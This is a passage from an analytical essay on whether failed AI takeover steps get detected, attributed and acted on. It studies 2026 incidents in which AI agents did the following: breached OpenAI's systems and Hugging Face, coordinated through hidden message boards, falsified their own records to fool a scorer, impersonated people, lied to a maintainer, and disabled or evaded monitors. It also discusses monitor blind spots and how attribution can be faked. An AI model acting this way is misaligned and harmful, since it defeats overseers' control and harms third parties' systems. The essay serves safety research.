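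It is unclear whether this counts as detection. If the team could have stopped the training, it tolerated what it saw. If it couldn't, and told nobody who could, the first step in the chain failed even though people had seen what was happening.

Leaving the board in place may have made later agents behave worse. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), on 11 June OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model that had access to the messages earlier agents had left. OpenAI later reviewed a training run behind the model that led the July attack and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during it.

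On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the research network for open entry points. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

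OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. Possibly, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, the responders may have thought the scan was part of the test. If so, they identified the right agents but didn't recognise that the agents were acting against OpenAI's wishes, so they completed only half of attribution. If they did recognise it, this was a clear case of tolerance.

The agents kept using their new access for another week, until they overloaded Artifactory and it crashed late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July they had removed the shared login, blocked the known weak points and put a rebuilt version back in service. OpenAI thought this had solved the problem, according to Axios's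 *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

A company can apparently detect the same thing several times without the people in charge finding out. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board at this point, or understand why the communication between agents mattered. Yet its responders had identified the board little more than a week earlier, and another team had seen it in May. Fortune (2026), however, reports that OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and took away the agents' ability to post them. Both accounts could be true if the engineers who cleared the board didn't tell their leaders what it meant.

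### From the restart to the breach

OpenAI let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. The first runs in the investigation's data began at around 21:00 UTC. By OpenAI's dating, agents first reached the outside internet about three hours later and first posted on a new message board on the afternoon of 8 July. They now wrote their messages as folder names.

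The repairs blocked three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. But the repairs covered only the routes OpenAI knew about, and the agents found others.

The rebuild had also erased the old messages, so the new agents couldn't have learned from reading them. But many of these agents ran on the model OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them, in which case removing the board left in place a model that had learned to make one.

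Individual runs often ended without stopping the others. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later coordinated hundreds of agents. Another agent volunteered to try something that might crash its environment and never reported back. The others concluded that the method was fatal and warned each other not to repeat it.

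On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. Agents first got data out of Hugging Face's internal systems early on 11 July, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrator access across several clusters of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

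Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the attacker took from 9 to 13 July (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Most of them failed and "went nowhere", but together they opened a path into the company (Fortune, 2026). If one failed action ended an attempt, this attack would have ended at the start.

The attack slowed at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. OpenAI can't have stopped them in response to the breach, because it didn't yet know about the breach. The attack was already winding down when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. At least one agent treated the lockout as a temporary fault and waited.

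### Working out whose agents they were

Hugging Face's monitoring system identified the break-in by connecting several warnings. The system used language models to sort real warnings from routine noise. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish.

That was correct, but Hugging Face didn't know which model was involved or who was running it. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one (which anyone can download and run) with no safeguards. It reported the attack to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still didn't link the attack to OpenAI.

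AI companies' safeguards also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but these blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. The company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, so the blocked requests probably caused little delay.

Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing who was responsible. It fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and it hadn't realised they were its own. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

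This looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal service two weeks earlier, and Hugging Face had said the attacker seemed to be using software built for security research. But many others run AI agents, and OpenAI believed it had fixed its own problem.

OpenAI found the link through a separate investigation. On 19 July, monitoring picked up unusual activity inside its research systems, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the breach. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the breach ended, using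 evidence from both companies.

### The shutdown

OpenAI's response on 19 July was much stronger than the earlier ones, but responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs only at 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the alert at 12:03. During that time, agents gained full control of an underlying machine, created an administrator account and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents interfered with the tool. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would have had good reason to interfere with it, and Cotra worries about rogue deployments partly for this reason.

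On the same day, agents running on a different unreleased model found a stolen signing key and code that earlier agents had left in a shared storage area. They used these to give themselves administrator access again. At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI's Eric Wallace made the general point that once one model has found a way in, "it can leave the door open for other agents" (IANS Research, *Black Hat*, 2026).

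These agents ran on a model trained differently from the one behind the breach, but they could still start where the earlier agents had stopped. A retry can therefore begin with an advantage, even when a different model makes it. Shutting down the first model wouldn't have removed that advantage unless someone also found what its agents had left behind. The later agents aren't evidence that OpenAI's clean-up failed, because they got in before it began.

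On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs, cut the research environment's network access and removed Artifactory from the environment. The company publicly disclosed its role the next day.

OpenAI staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down everything running on the family of research models involved, and they locked away the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which was still in light use. It therefore took ten days from the alert to find every known version, even though OpenAI was searching its own systems and, as far as anyone has reported, none of the versions was trying to hide.

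The shutdown didn't include GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, which customers could already use. It accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved, and OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have prevented this behaviour. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, a model that reviews other models' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is a reasonable argument for keeping GPT-5.6 Sol available, but the shutdown still stopped only one of the two models.

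### What the agents wanted, and who checked

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.

The attack was based on a misunderstanding. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have just submitted their answers.

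OpenAI's account is slightly different and says that the agents went looking for solutions online. Both motives were probably present, and neither involves wanting to control people. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, an AI classifier labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' work. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

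The agents also put great effort into falsifying the records of their own actions, but they did this to deceive the scorer. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but rarely about how to avoid being noticed by people. None of them tried to warn a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. OpenAI's staff therefore had no help from the agents, but they also faced little of the deliberate concealment that we would expect in a takeover attempt.

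Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't question the main model. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had were millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them.

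A more important limit is that they didn't examine how OpenAI's staff responded, so we depend on OpenAI's own account of the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June and the final shutdown. The company admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the same events more bluntly, as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Outsiders may learn more, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company.

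### Two ways to read the case

In terms of the links between a failed step and the end of an attempt, the main events look like this:

| Date | Detection | Attribution | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw the messages and internet access | To agents | Tolerance, or a warning that reached nobody able to act |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | To agents in the evaluation, perhaps as normal test behaviour | Tolerance |
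| 5 July | Responders found the compromise after an outage | Incomplete, because leaders didn't know about the messaging | A patch, then a restart two days later |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion | To AI agents, but not to OpenAI | A response that protected Hugging Face only |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the breach | Missed | A customer enquiry |
| 19–29 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert | To OpenAI's own agents, then to the breach | Shutdown of the model family |

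Someone who thinks failures are usually setbacks can point to the first three rows. OpenAI's monitoring worked. People noticed the agents more than six weeks before the breach and traced them to the evaluation two weeks before it, but responded too weakly to prevent what followed. The agents also recovered quickly from the one real countermeasure.

The last row supports the opposite view. When OpenAI finally understood what was happening, it gave up a model it had invested in and stopped work on everything derived from it. It was still pausing some work on other models in late August. A sceptic could add that the agents were caught long before they could have threatened anyone's control over AI, and that the response grew stronger as the incidents became more serious. That pattern roughly matches the earlier calculation in which *q* rises after each failure.

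But OpenAI seems to have responded more to damage than to the discovery of misbehaviour. It did little when its staff saw the agents misbehaving, acted when a service crashed, and shut the model family down after learning that it had attacked another company. The sceptic also has a partial answer to this, since responders began stopping the evaluations on 19 July, before they knew of any link to Hugging Face. A serious compromise of OpenAI's own systems was enough to make them do that, but it is harder to know whether it would have been enough to make OpenAI shut down the model family.

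The two sides could also disagree about how many attempts there were. SC Media (2026) describes the compromise in early July as a separate incident from the attack on Hugging Face, which would mean that OpenAI ended one incident and then faced another. Fortune instead describes persistent agents that found a new way to communicate, in which case the repairs would have only set them back. Although the runs were new, many used the same model for the same kind of test, so Fortune's description is more useful for judging whether the danger had passed.

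The case suggests that the response to alerts needs strengthening more than detection does. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have helped only if the team had acted, and in June an alert two weeks before the breach hadn't been enough. OpenAI has addressed this problem more directly with a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue, although they might have thought they had one.

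### Why the case doesn't give a value for *q*

The value of *q* we calculate from these events depends almost entirely on what we count as a failed step. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents four times, and the fourth time led to the shutdown. If we count only those four, *q* is 25%. But most of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered also failed. If we count each of those as a failed step, and the shutdown as the one fatal failure, *q* is about 0.01%.

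The agents' aims also make it hard to estimate *q* from this case. An AI trying to take over would probably hide more carefully, which would lower the chance of detection. But people would probably respond more forcefully to evidence that an AI wanted control than to evidence that it was cheating in a test. These differences push *q* in opposite directions, and we can't tell from this case which is larger.

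The agents were also separate runs with their own tasks, and most had no common plan until they found the message board. Some runs ended when their budgets ran out, and others were killed. A new run sometimes repeated what an old one had done because it had inherited notes or credentials, and sometimes because it was a similar agent that faced a similar obstacle and had the same idea. Only the first case is clearly an attempt resuming after a setback.

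We know about this case because it became serious. Suppose AI companies had 1,000 incidents like the one in May, and staff had an independent 80% chance of ending each incident every time they noticed it. They would end 800 the first time they noticed them, and only about eight would continue after the third. If the public heard only about those eight, companies would appear to ignore warnings almost every time. OpenAI published the May sighting only because it was investigating what happened in July. Companies have little reason to write long reports about incidents that their staff stopped on the first day.

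## When failures go unnoticed or are blamed on something else

OpenAI's staff did too little about the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face, but they did notice them. In several other cases in 2026, AI agents broke into a system or tried to, and nobody who could have stopped them found out for months. None of these cases was a takeover attempt, but they are useful evidence about detection and attribution, which both come before any decision about how to respond.

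### Where the evidence of a failure ends up

A failed step usually leaves a record, such as a rejected password in a log, but the record can get lost among ordinary entries or never reach anyone able to stop the AI. This is especially likely when the AI acts outside its developer's network. If it fails to log in to a website, the site's owner has the log, but only the developer can turn off the AI, and neither has much reason to contact the other about it.

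Good defences can make a failure more likely to go unnoticed, because they deal with it before anyone wonders where it came from. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while generating practice tasks. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, so nobody had a reason to ask whether an AI had written it. Anthropic disclosed the incident 83 days later.

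On 28 May and 9 June, AI agents sent the website of Library and Archives Canada 899 search requests about divorces between 1905 and 1911. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) reports that 13 of the requests carried code that probed for weaknesses. The attempts seem to have failed. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website* reports that the evidence came from Portugal's national web archive, which had captured the requests. Transluce, an American research lab, told the Canadian government about the attempts four months after the first one.

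Other cases took about as long to come to light:

| Case | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August (54 days) | 24 September (98 days) |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April, for the earliest | 24 July (about three months) | 30 July (about three months) |
| A fourth incident (Anthropic) | January | August (about seven months) | 9 September (about eight months) |
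| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May | — | 18 September (about four months) |
| Library and Archives Canada (developer uncertain) | 28 May and 9 June | By 28 September (up to 123 days) | 30 September (up to 125 days) |

The Associated Press timeline gives no date for Google's own discovery. Google disclosed the hacks after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into parts of the portal it had no permission to use. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found this while reviewing its models' past activity and told the Australian government 30 days later. The prime minister complained that this was too slow. Some of the delay in the table comes from companies deciding when to disclose incidents, but most of the delay before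 11 August came from failing to detect what had happened.

Anthropic also found its incidents by going back over old records, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began the review on 23 July because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It searched 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

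These were successful break-ins, so they should have been easier to notice than failed ones. A company that can lose several hundred rows of data without realising it will probably also miss an attempt that gets no further than the login page.

### Who noticed in the AISI test

Sometimes people notice a failed step quickly but can't do anything about the AI behind it. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with open internet access and some safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

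In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities, and used those identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. According to Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, when a bystander pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote its history to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the agent then considered continuing under another identity.

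The maintainer and the bystander had caught the attack, but neither could turn off the agent. AISI learned of it separately on the morning of 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity started. Its general security monitoring had picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

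This was much faster than the discoveries in the table, and AISI deserves some credit for it. But the alarm depended on the agent choosing to use Tor. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and it accepts that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

### How long people miss human intruders

Security companies have much more data on human intruders. Mandiant, which is owned by Google, reports in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders had gone unnoticed for a median of 11 days in the break-ins it investigated in 2024, down from 416 days in 2011. In 57% of the 2024 cases, the victim first heard about the break-in from an outsider, such as the police, a security company or the intruder.

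Ransomware gangs announce themselves when they want their money, and in those cases the median time to discovery was five days. It was 10 days when victims found the intruder themselves and 26 when another outsider warned them. An AI trying to take over would have no reason to send a ransom note, so the overall median of 11 days probably understates how long its intrusion would go unnoticed.

A delay matters most if the AI can use the time. Suppose that, after a failed step, an AI needs another week to copy itself somewhere safe, and that people have the same chance of finding the failure each day until they find it. If the median delay is 11 days, they have about a 36% chance of finding it within that week. If the median is 54 days, which is how long OpenAI took in the Medicare case, the chance is about 9%.

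Some human plots have failed repeatedly without anyone outside noticing. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. In 1990, its members drove around Tokyo and other places spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin, as Danzig and colleagues (2011) describe in *Aum Shinrikyo*. Because no one fell ill, outsiders had no reason to investigate.

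In the summer of 1993, members of Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Kameido, a district of Tokyo. This time the neighbours noticed a terrible smell and complained. Officials took a sample of fluid from the outside of the building but didn't discover what it was. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004), in *Bacillus anthracis Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, tested the sample years later and found a strain of anthrax used in animal vaccines, which is nearly harmless to people.

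These attacks failed so completely that no one recognized them as attacks. The group kept its people, money and buildings, and went on to try nerve gas. An AI's failures could also go unnoticed if they happen during quiet preparation, though failures on most computer systems would leave better records than an attack on a Tokyo street.

### Why investigators suspect something else

When people notice something wrong, they usually start with the most familiar explanation, which is often sensible. Suppose an AI acting against its overseers' wishes causes one in every 1,000 unusual events on a company's network. While investigating one of these events, an engineer finds a clue that is ten times as likely if such an AI is responsible as if one isn't. The chance that an AI is responsible is still only about 1%.

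An engineer who suspects a fault or a human intruder will be right nearly every time. But a takeover attempt might need the engineer to be wrong only a few times, and an AI could choose methods that resemble common problems. People would do better to consider how harmful each explanation would be if true, as well as how likely it is, and to investigate the dangerous ones for longer.

### Blaming a malfunction

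Stuxnet, a computer worm that most accounts attribute to the US and Israel, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by taking over the controllers that ran its centrifuges. According to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), one version raised the pressure inside the centrifuges and a later one changed their speed. While the earlier version was at work, the operators saw a recording of normal readings.

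The centrifuges also broke often without any sabotage. In *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), Zetter writes that Iran would normally have replaced up to 10% of them, or about 800, in a year. Inspectors noticed that something was wrong around the start of 2010, when technicians removed perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 within a few months, but even this was only an increase in a familiar problem.

Sanger (2012) reported in The New York Times that the Iranians blamed bad parts and their own engineers, and dismissed some staff, but also suspected sabotage and shut down whole groups of machines to look for it. They seem to have searched the machines, but the cause was in the software. Sanger's account comes partly from unnamed people involved in the operation, who may have enjoyed making their opponents look foolish.

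In June 2010, a small antivirus company in Belarus discovered the Stuxnet worm while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. Researchers took about five more months to work out that it was designed to damage centrifuges. Stuxnet isn't an example of a failed step, because it broke centrifuges as the attackers intended. But people who mistook successful sabotage for faulty equipment could easily make the same mistake about sabotage that fails.

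When an AI model misbehaves in a test, people can blame the test instead of the model. In its July report, Anthropic described three break-ins by its models as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This was partly right, since the set-up was faulty. The models had also repeatedly written that they thought they were in a simulation.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they said they believed. After more tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to risk harm to complete a task. Anthropic corrected itself in less than two months, but it had the full written record and nobody was interfering with the investigation.

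### Blaming a person

On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto. Its targets were judges hearing a land dispute involving the group. The judges survived, but the gas killed eight other people, one of whom died in 2008 after years of illness.

The police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a local resident who had called for help. His wife was the woman who later died. They searched his home the next day and found chemicals, and newspapers treated him as the culprit. Within a week chemists had identified the gas as sarin, which Kono could not realistically have made, but he remained under suspicion. The police cleared him only after Aum members released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people.

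The police detected the attack, identified the weapon and began a serious investigation, but the group still had almost nine months to try again. It might have had longer if nobody had linked it to the attack. In January 1995, a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near one of the group's compounds, and the group destroyed most of its stock. Danzig and colleagues describe the sarin used in the subway attack as a hurried, impure batch. Attribution therefore probably saved many lives, even though it was late and incomplete and didn't end the attempt.

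A person is also a natural suspect when an AI breaks into a computer system. On 11 May 2026, hundreds of malicious packages began to appear on RubyGems, which distributes code written in the programming language Ruby. The next day, a member of its security team called this a "major malicious attack", according to Willison's *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the packages puzzled researchers because they mostly collected already public information from British local government websites.

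Four months later, three researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and they retrieved files by the same methods as agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they were doing benign tasks. RubyGems still couldn't tell whether AI agents had made the packages, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*.

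An AI can make this kind of mistake more likely by pretending to be human, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test. In October, the AI Incident Database recorded another case, in which a safety-testing firm's agents probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Someone who deals with a fake employee will probably look first for a human impostor.

### Blaming the wrong AI

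An investigator who correctly suspects an AI still has to work out whose it is. Transluce thought the Canadian probes resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but wouldn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI. That seems right, since agents from different companies may use the same tools and tricks. But without a confident attribution, no company has a clear duty to find the agents and stop them.

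The signs that investigators use are also easy to fake. In another 2026 incident, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Roughly half of their accounts had names that referred to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). The agents were OpenAI's, but another company's agents could have used the same names. An AI attempting a takeover might do this deliberately, and the wrong company would then spend days searching its own records.

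An attack is also harder to trace to a particular model when a testing company was running it. A firm called Irregular ran the exercises in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations. A victim who traced the attack to Irregular would still have had to find out which developer's model was responsible. This would be a fairly small problem if everyone cooperated, but it would take time.

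### Calling it overeagerness

People may also identify the right AI but conclude that it was only trying too hard. According to Digital Trends' *Once again, AI agents tried to break into a government website*, OpenAI said that its agents' activity on US government websites mostly involved routine tasks in which they overstepped limits that nobody had defined clearly enough. People who accept this kind of explanation can still recognize that the agents did something wrong, but they blame the wrong cause if they treat a model that ignores its overseers as one that misunderstood them.

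Experts disagree about how far the explanation goes. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says of the AISI case, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried because agents from several developers keep choosing routes that nobody authorised. He points out that the companies still haven't managed to prevent this, despite enormous financial incentives to do so.

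The explanation can be partly tested, because an AI that has only misunderstood its instructions should stop when someone corrects the misunderstanding. Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the July break-ins and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 changed little when it saw stronger evidence that it was on the real internet, and it stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable.

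The Associated Press reports that Anthropic later reviewed the AISI case and found it very difficult to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack, even after telling it that the developers were real. So overeagerness is a reasonable explanation for Opus 4.7 but a weaker one for Mythos 5. Neither result suggests that the models were seeking power, and Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond the task.

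### Reasons to expect better detection

Detection may be easier than the long delays suggest. Most of these agents weren't trying to hide from people. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that its agents rarely considered human observers, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents. Companies missed these events mainly because they weren't looking, which they can change fairly cheaply.

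Monitoring has already improved, and an incident in September is better evidence of this than OpenAI's claim that it would now have had more than a day's warning of the July breach. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had taken 54 days to find the Medicare break-in, which happened three months earlier.

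Mediafax reports that OpenAI's review of the September incident found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route, and that the company's monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them. OpenAI had also misread some alerts. When an agent got out but didn't find the information it was looking for, OpenAI sometimes took this as a sign that the agent hadn't got out at all.

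Monitors may also keep missing the same attacks. When Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, the monitoring caught eight every time and never caught 20, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. If each trial had given an independent 50% chance of catching each attack, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten trials. Adding more monitors does little good if they share blind spots, so the earlier example in which three independent sensors catch 88% of intruders is optimistic for AI.

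A model's own reasoning can cause a monitor to miss an attack. Anthropic tested several new monitors on the records of its incidents, and most would have caught or blocked most of the attacks. But one type, which reads what the model writes while working, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. Mythos 5 apparently did this without trying to fool anyone, so a model that was trying to might do it more often.

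The claim that agents don't hide already has some exceptions. When the German wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to find a backup, according to Fortune. In October, OpenAI reported agents disabling or weakening systems meant to catch them misbehaving, though according to NDTV, the company doesn't yet know whether the agents were evading oversight or just following instructions too eagerly.

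RubyGems, like Hugging Face, protected itself without knowing who was responsible. It paused new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 packages. A takeover attempt that met this kind of resistance everywhere would progress slowly, even if nobody stopped the AI at its source.

### Why the known cases understate the number missed

AI companies know about far more incidents than the public does. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from September, cites unnamed sources who say OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are reviewing tens of thousands of episodes. These episodes include agents getting past safeguards, escaping test environments and trying to avoid monitors. Some come from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most have caused no known harm.

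Tens of thousands of episodes is less alarming than it sounds, because companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. In one set of tests that Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't complete without escaping, it tried to escape 1.5% of the time. At that rate, a million such tests would produce 15,000 attempts. The figure also counts only episodes that someone has found, so it is little help in estimating how many went unnoticed.

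Outside researchers have found more incidents with little effort. Within hours of the first report on the German wiki, German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing other sites that the agents had used. He had told his own AI agent to look for the odd names and repeated phrases the agents left behind (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). He belongs to a group that has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. One was a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, where agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July, according to Fortune (2026).

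This method finds agents that use odd names on public websites. An agent that used ordinary names or worked inside a private network would be much harder to find. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless agents, which makes the evidence that agents don't hide a little weaker than it looks.

Ecologists can estimate how many animals they have missed by searching twice and comparing the results. If one search for AI incidents found 20, another found 15, and five appeared in both, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 ÷ 5, or 60. The two searches together would have found only 30. But this works only if the searches are independent. If both look for the same clues, they will find many of the same incidents, and the estimate will be too low.

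Anthropic searched twice. The first search missed a set of records that included the fourth incident, so Anthropic broadened the second to about 481 million transcripts, of which its AI reviewed 9.2 million in more detail. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that Anthropic hasn't overlooked many similar break-ins. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, because the search began by screening for signs of internet access, and it is no evidence about companies that haven't searched as thoroughly.

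The delays in the table are probably too short as well, since nobody can yet know about an incident from June 2026 that will take a year to discover. Suppose the true median delay is a year and people have the same chance each month of discovering an incident they haven't yet found. Four and a half months after any given date, they would have found only about 23% of the incidents from that date, and the median delay among those would be about two months.

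## When failures are recognised and tolerated

After people find a failure and trace it to the right AI, they have to decide whether to keep using that AI. OpenAI's on-call staff faced this choice on 27 June and let the evaluation run. From August 2026, company leaders made the choice knowing that their agents had broken into Hugging Face, so their decisions are better evidence about tolerance. None of the incidents these leaders were responding to was a takeover attempt.

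### Reasons to carry on

Pausing training costs money. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, some of its investors were already disappointed. Its quarterly revenue had grown by 18% to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. Leading US companies are also rarely more than a few months apart, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

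A company that continues after recognising a failure still has to use more computing power for closer supervision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

The harm so far has been small and the evidence often ambiguous. According to the Associated Press, the Australian portal that an OpenAI agent entered in June held only aggregate figures and no personal information. A company that gave up its best model over an incident like that would be accepting a large, certain loss to avoid harm that might never happen.

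People can reason this way without being reckless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a similar conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She explained why NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol had kept flying shuttles even though they knew hot gas was damaging the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design didn't allow for any damage, but the shuttle had returned safely when engineers first saw some in 1981, so they studied it, decided that it was within a safety margin and flew again. They judged worse damage on later flights against what they had already accepted.

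The night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. They struggled to show why this launch was different from the ones they had approved, and their managers overruled them.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the managers mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before. They didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. This differs from the Lemoine effect because here the earlier warnings were about a real fault that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

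A series of harmless failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose engineers think a fault causes a disaster either one time in 20 or one time in 100, and consider the two rates equally likely. After ten harmless occurrences, the probability that the lower rate is correct rises only from 50% to about 60%. Past cases are an even poorer guide with AI, because the next model will be more capable than the one whose misbehaviour did no damage.

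### OpenAI's two pauses

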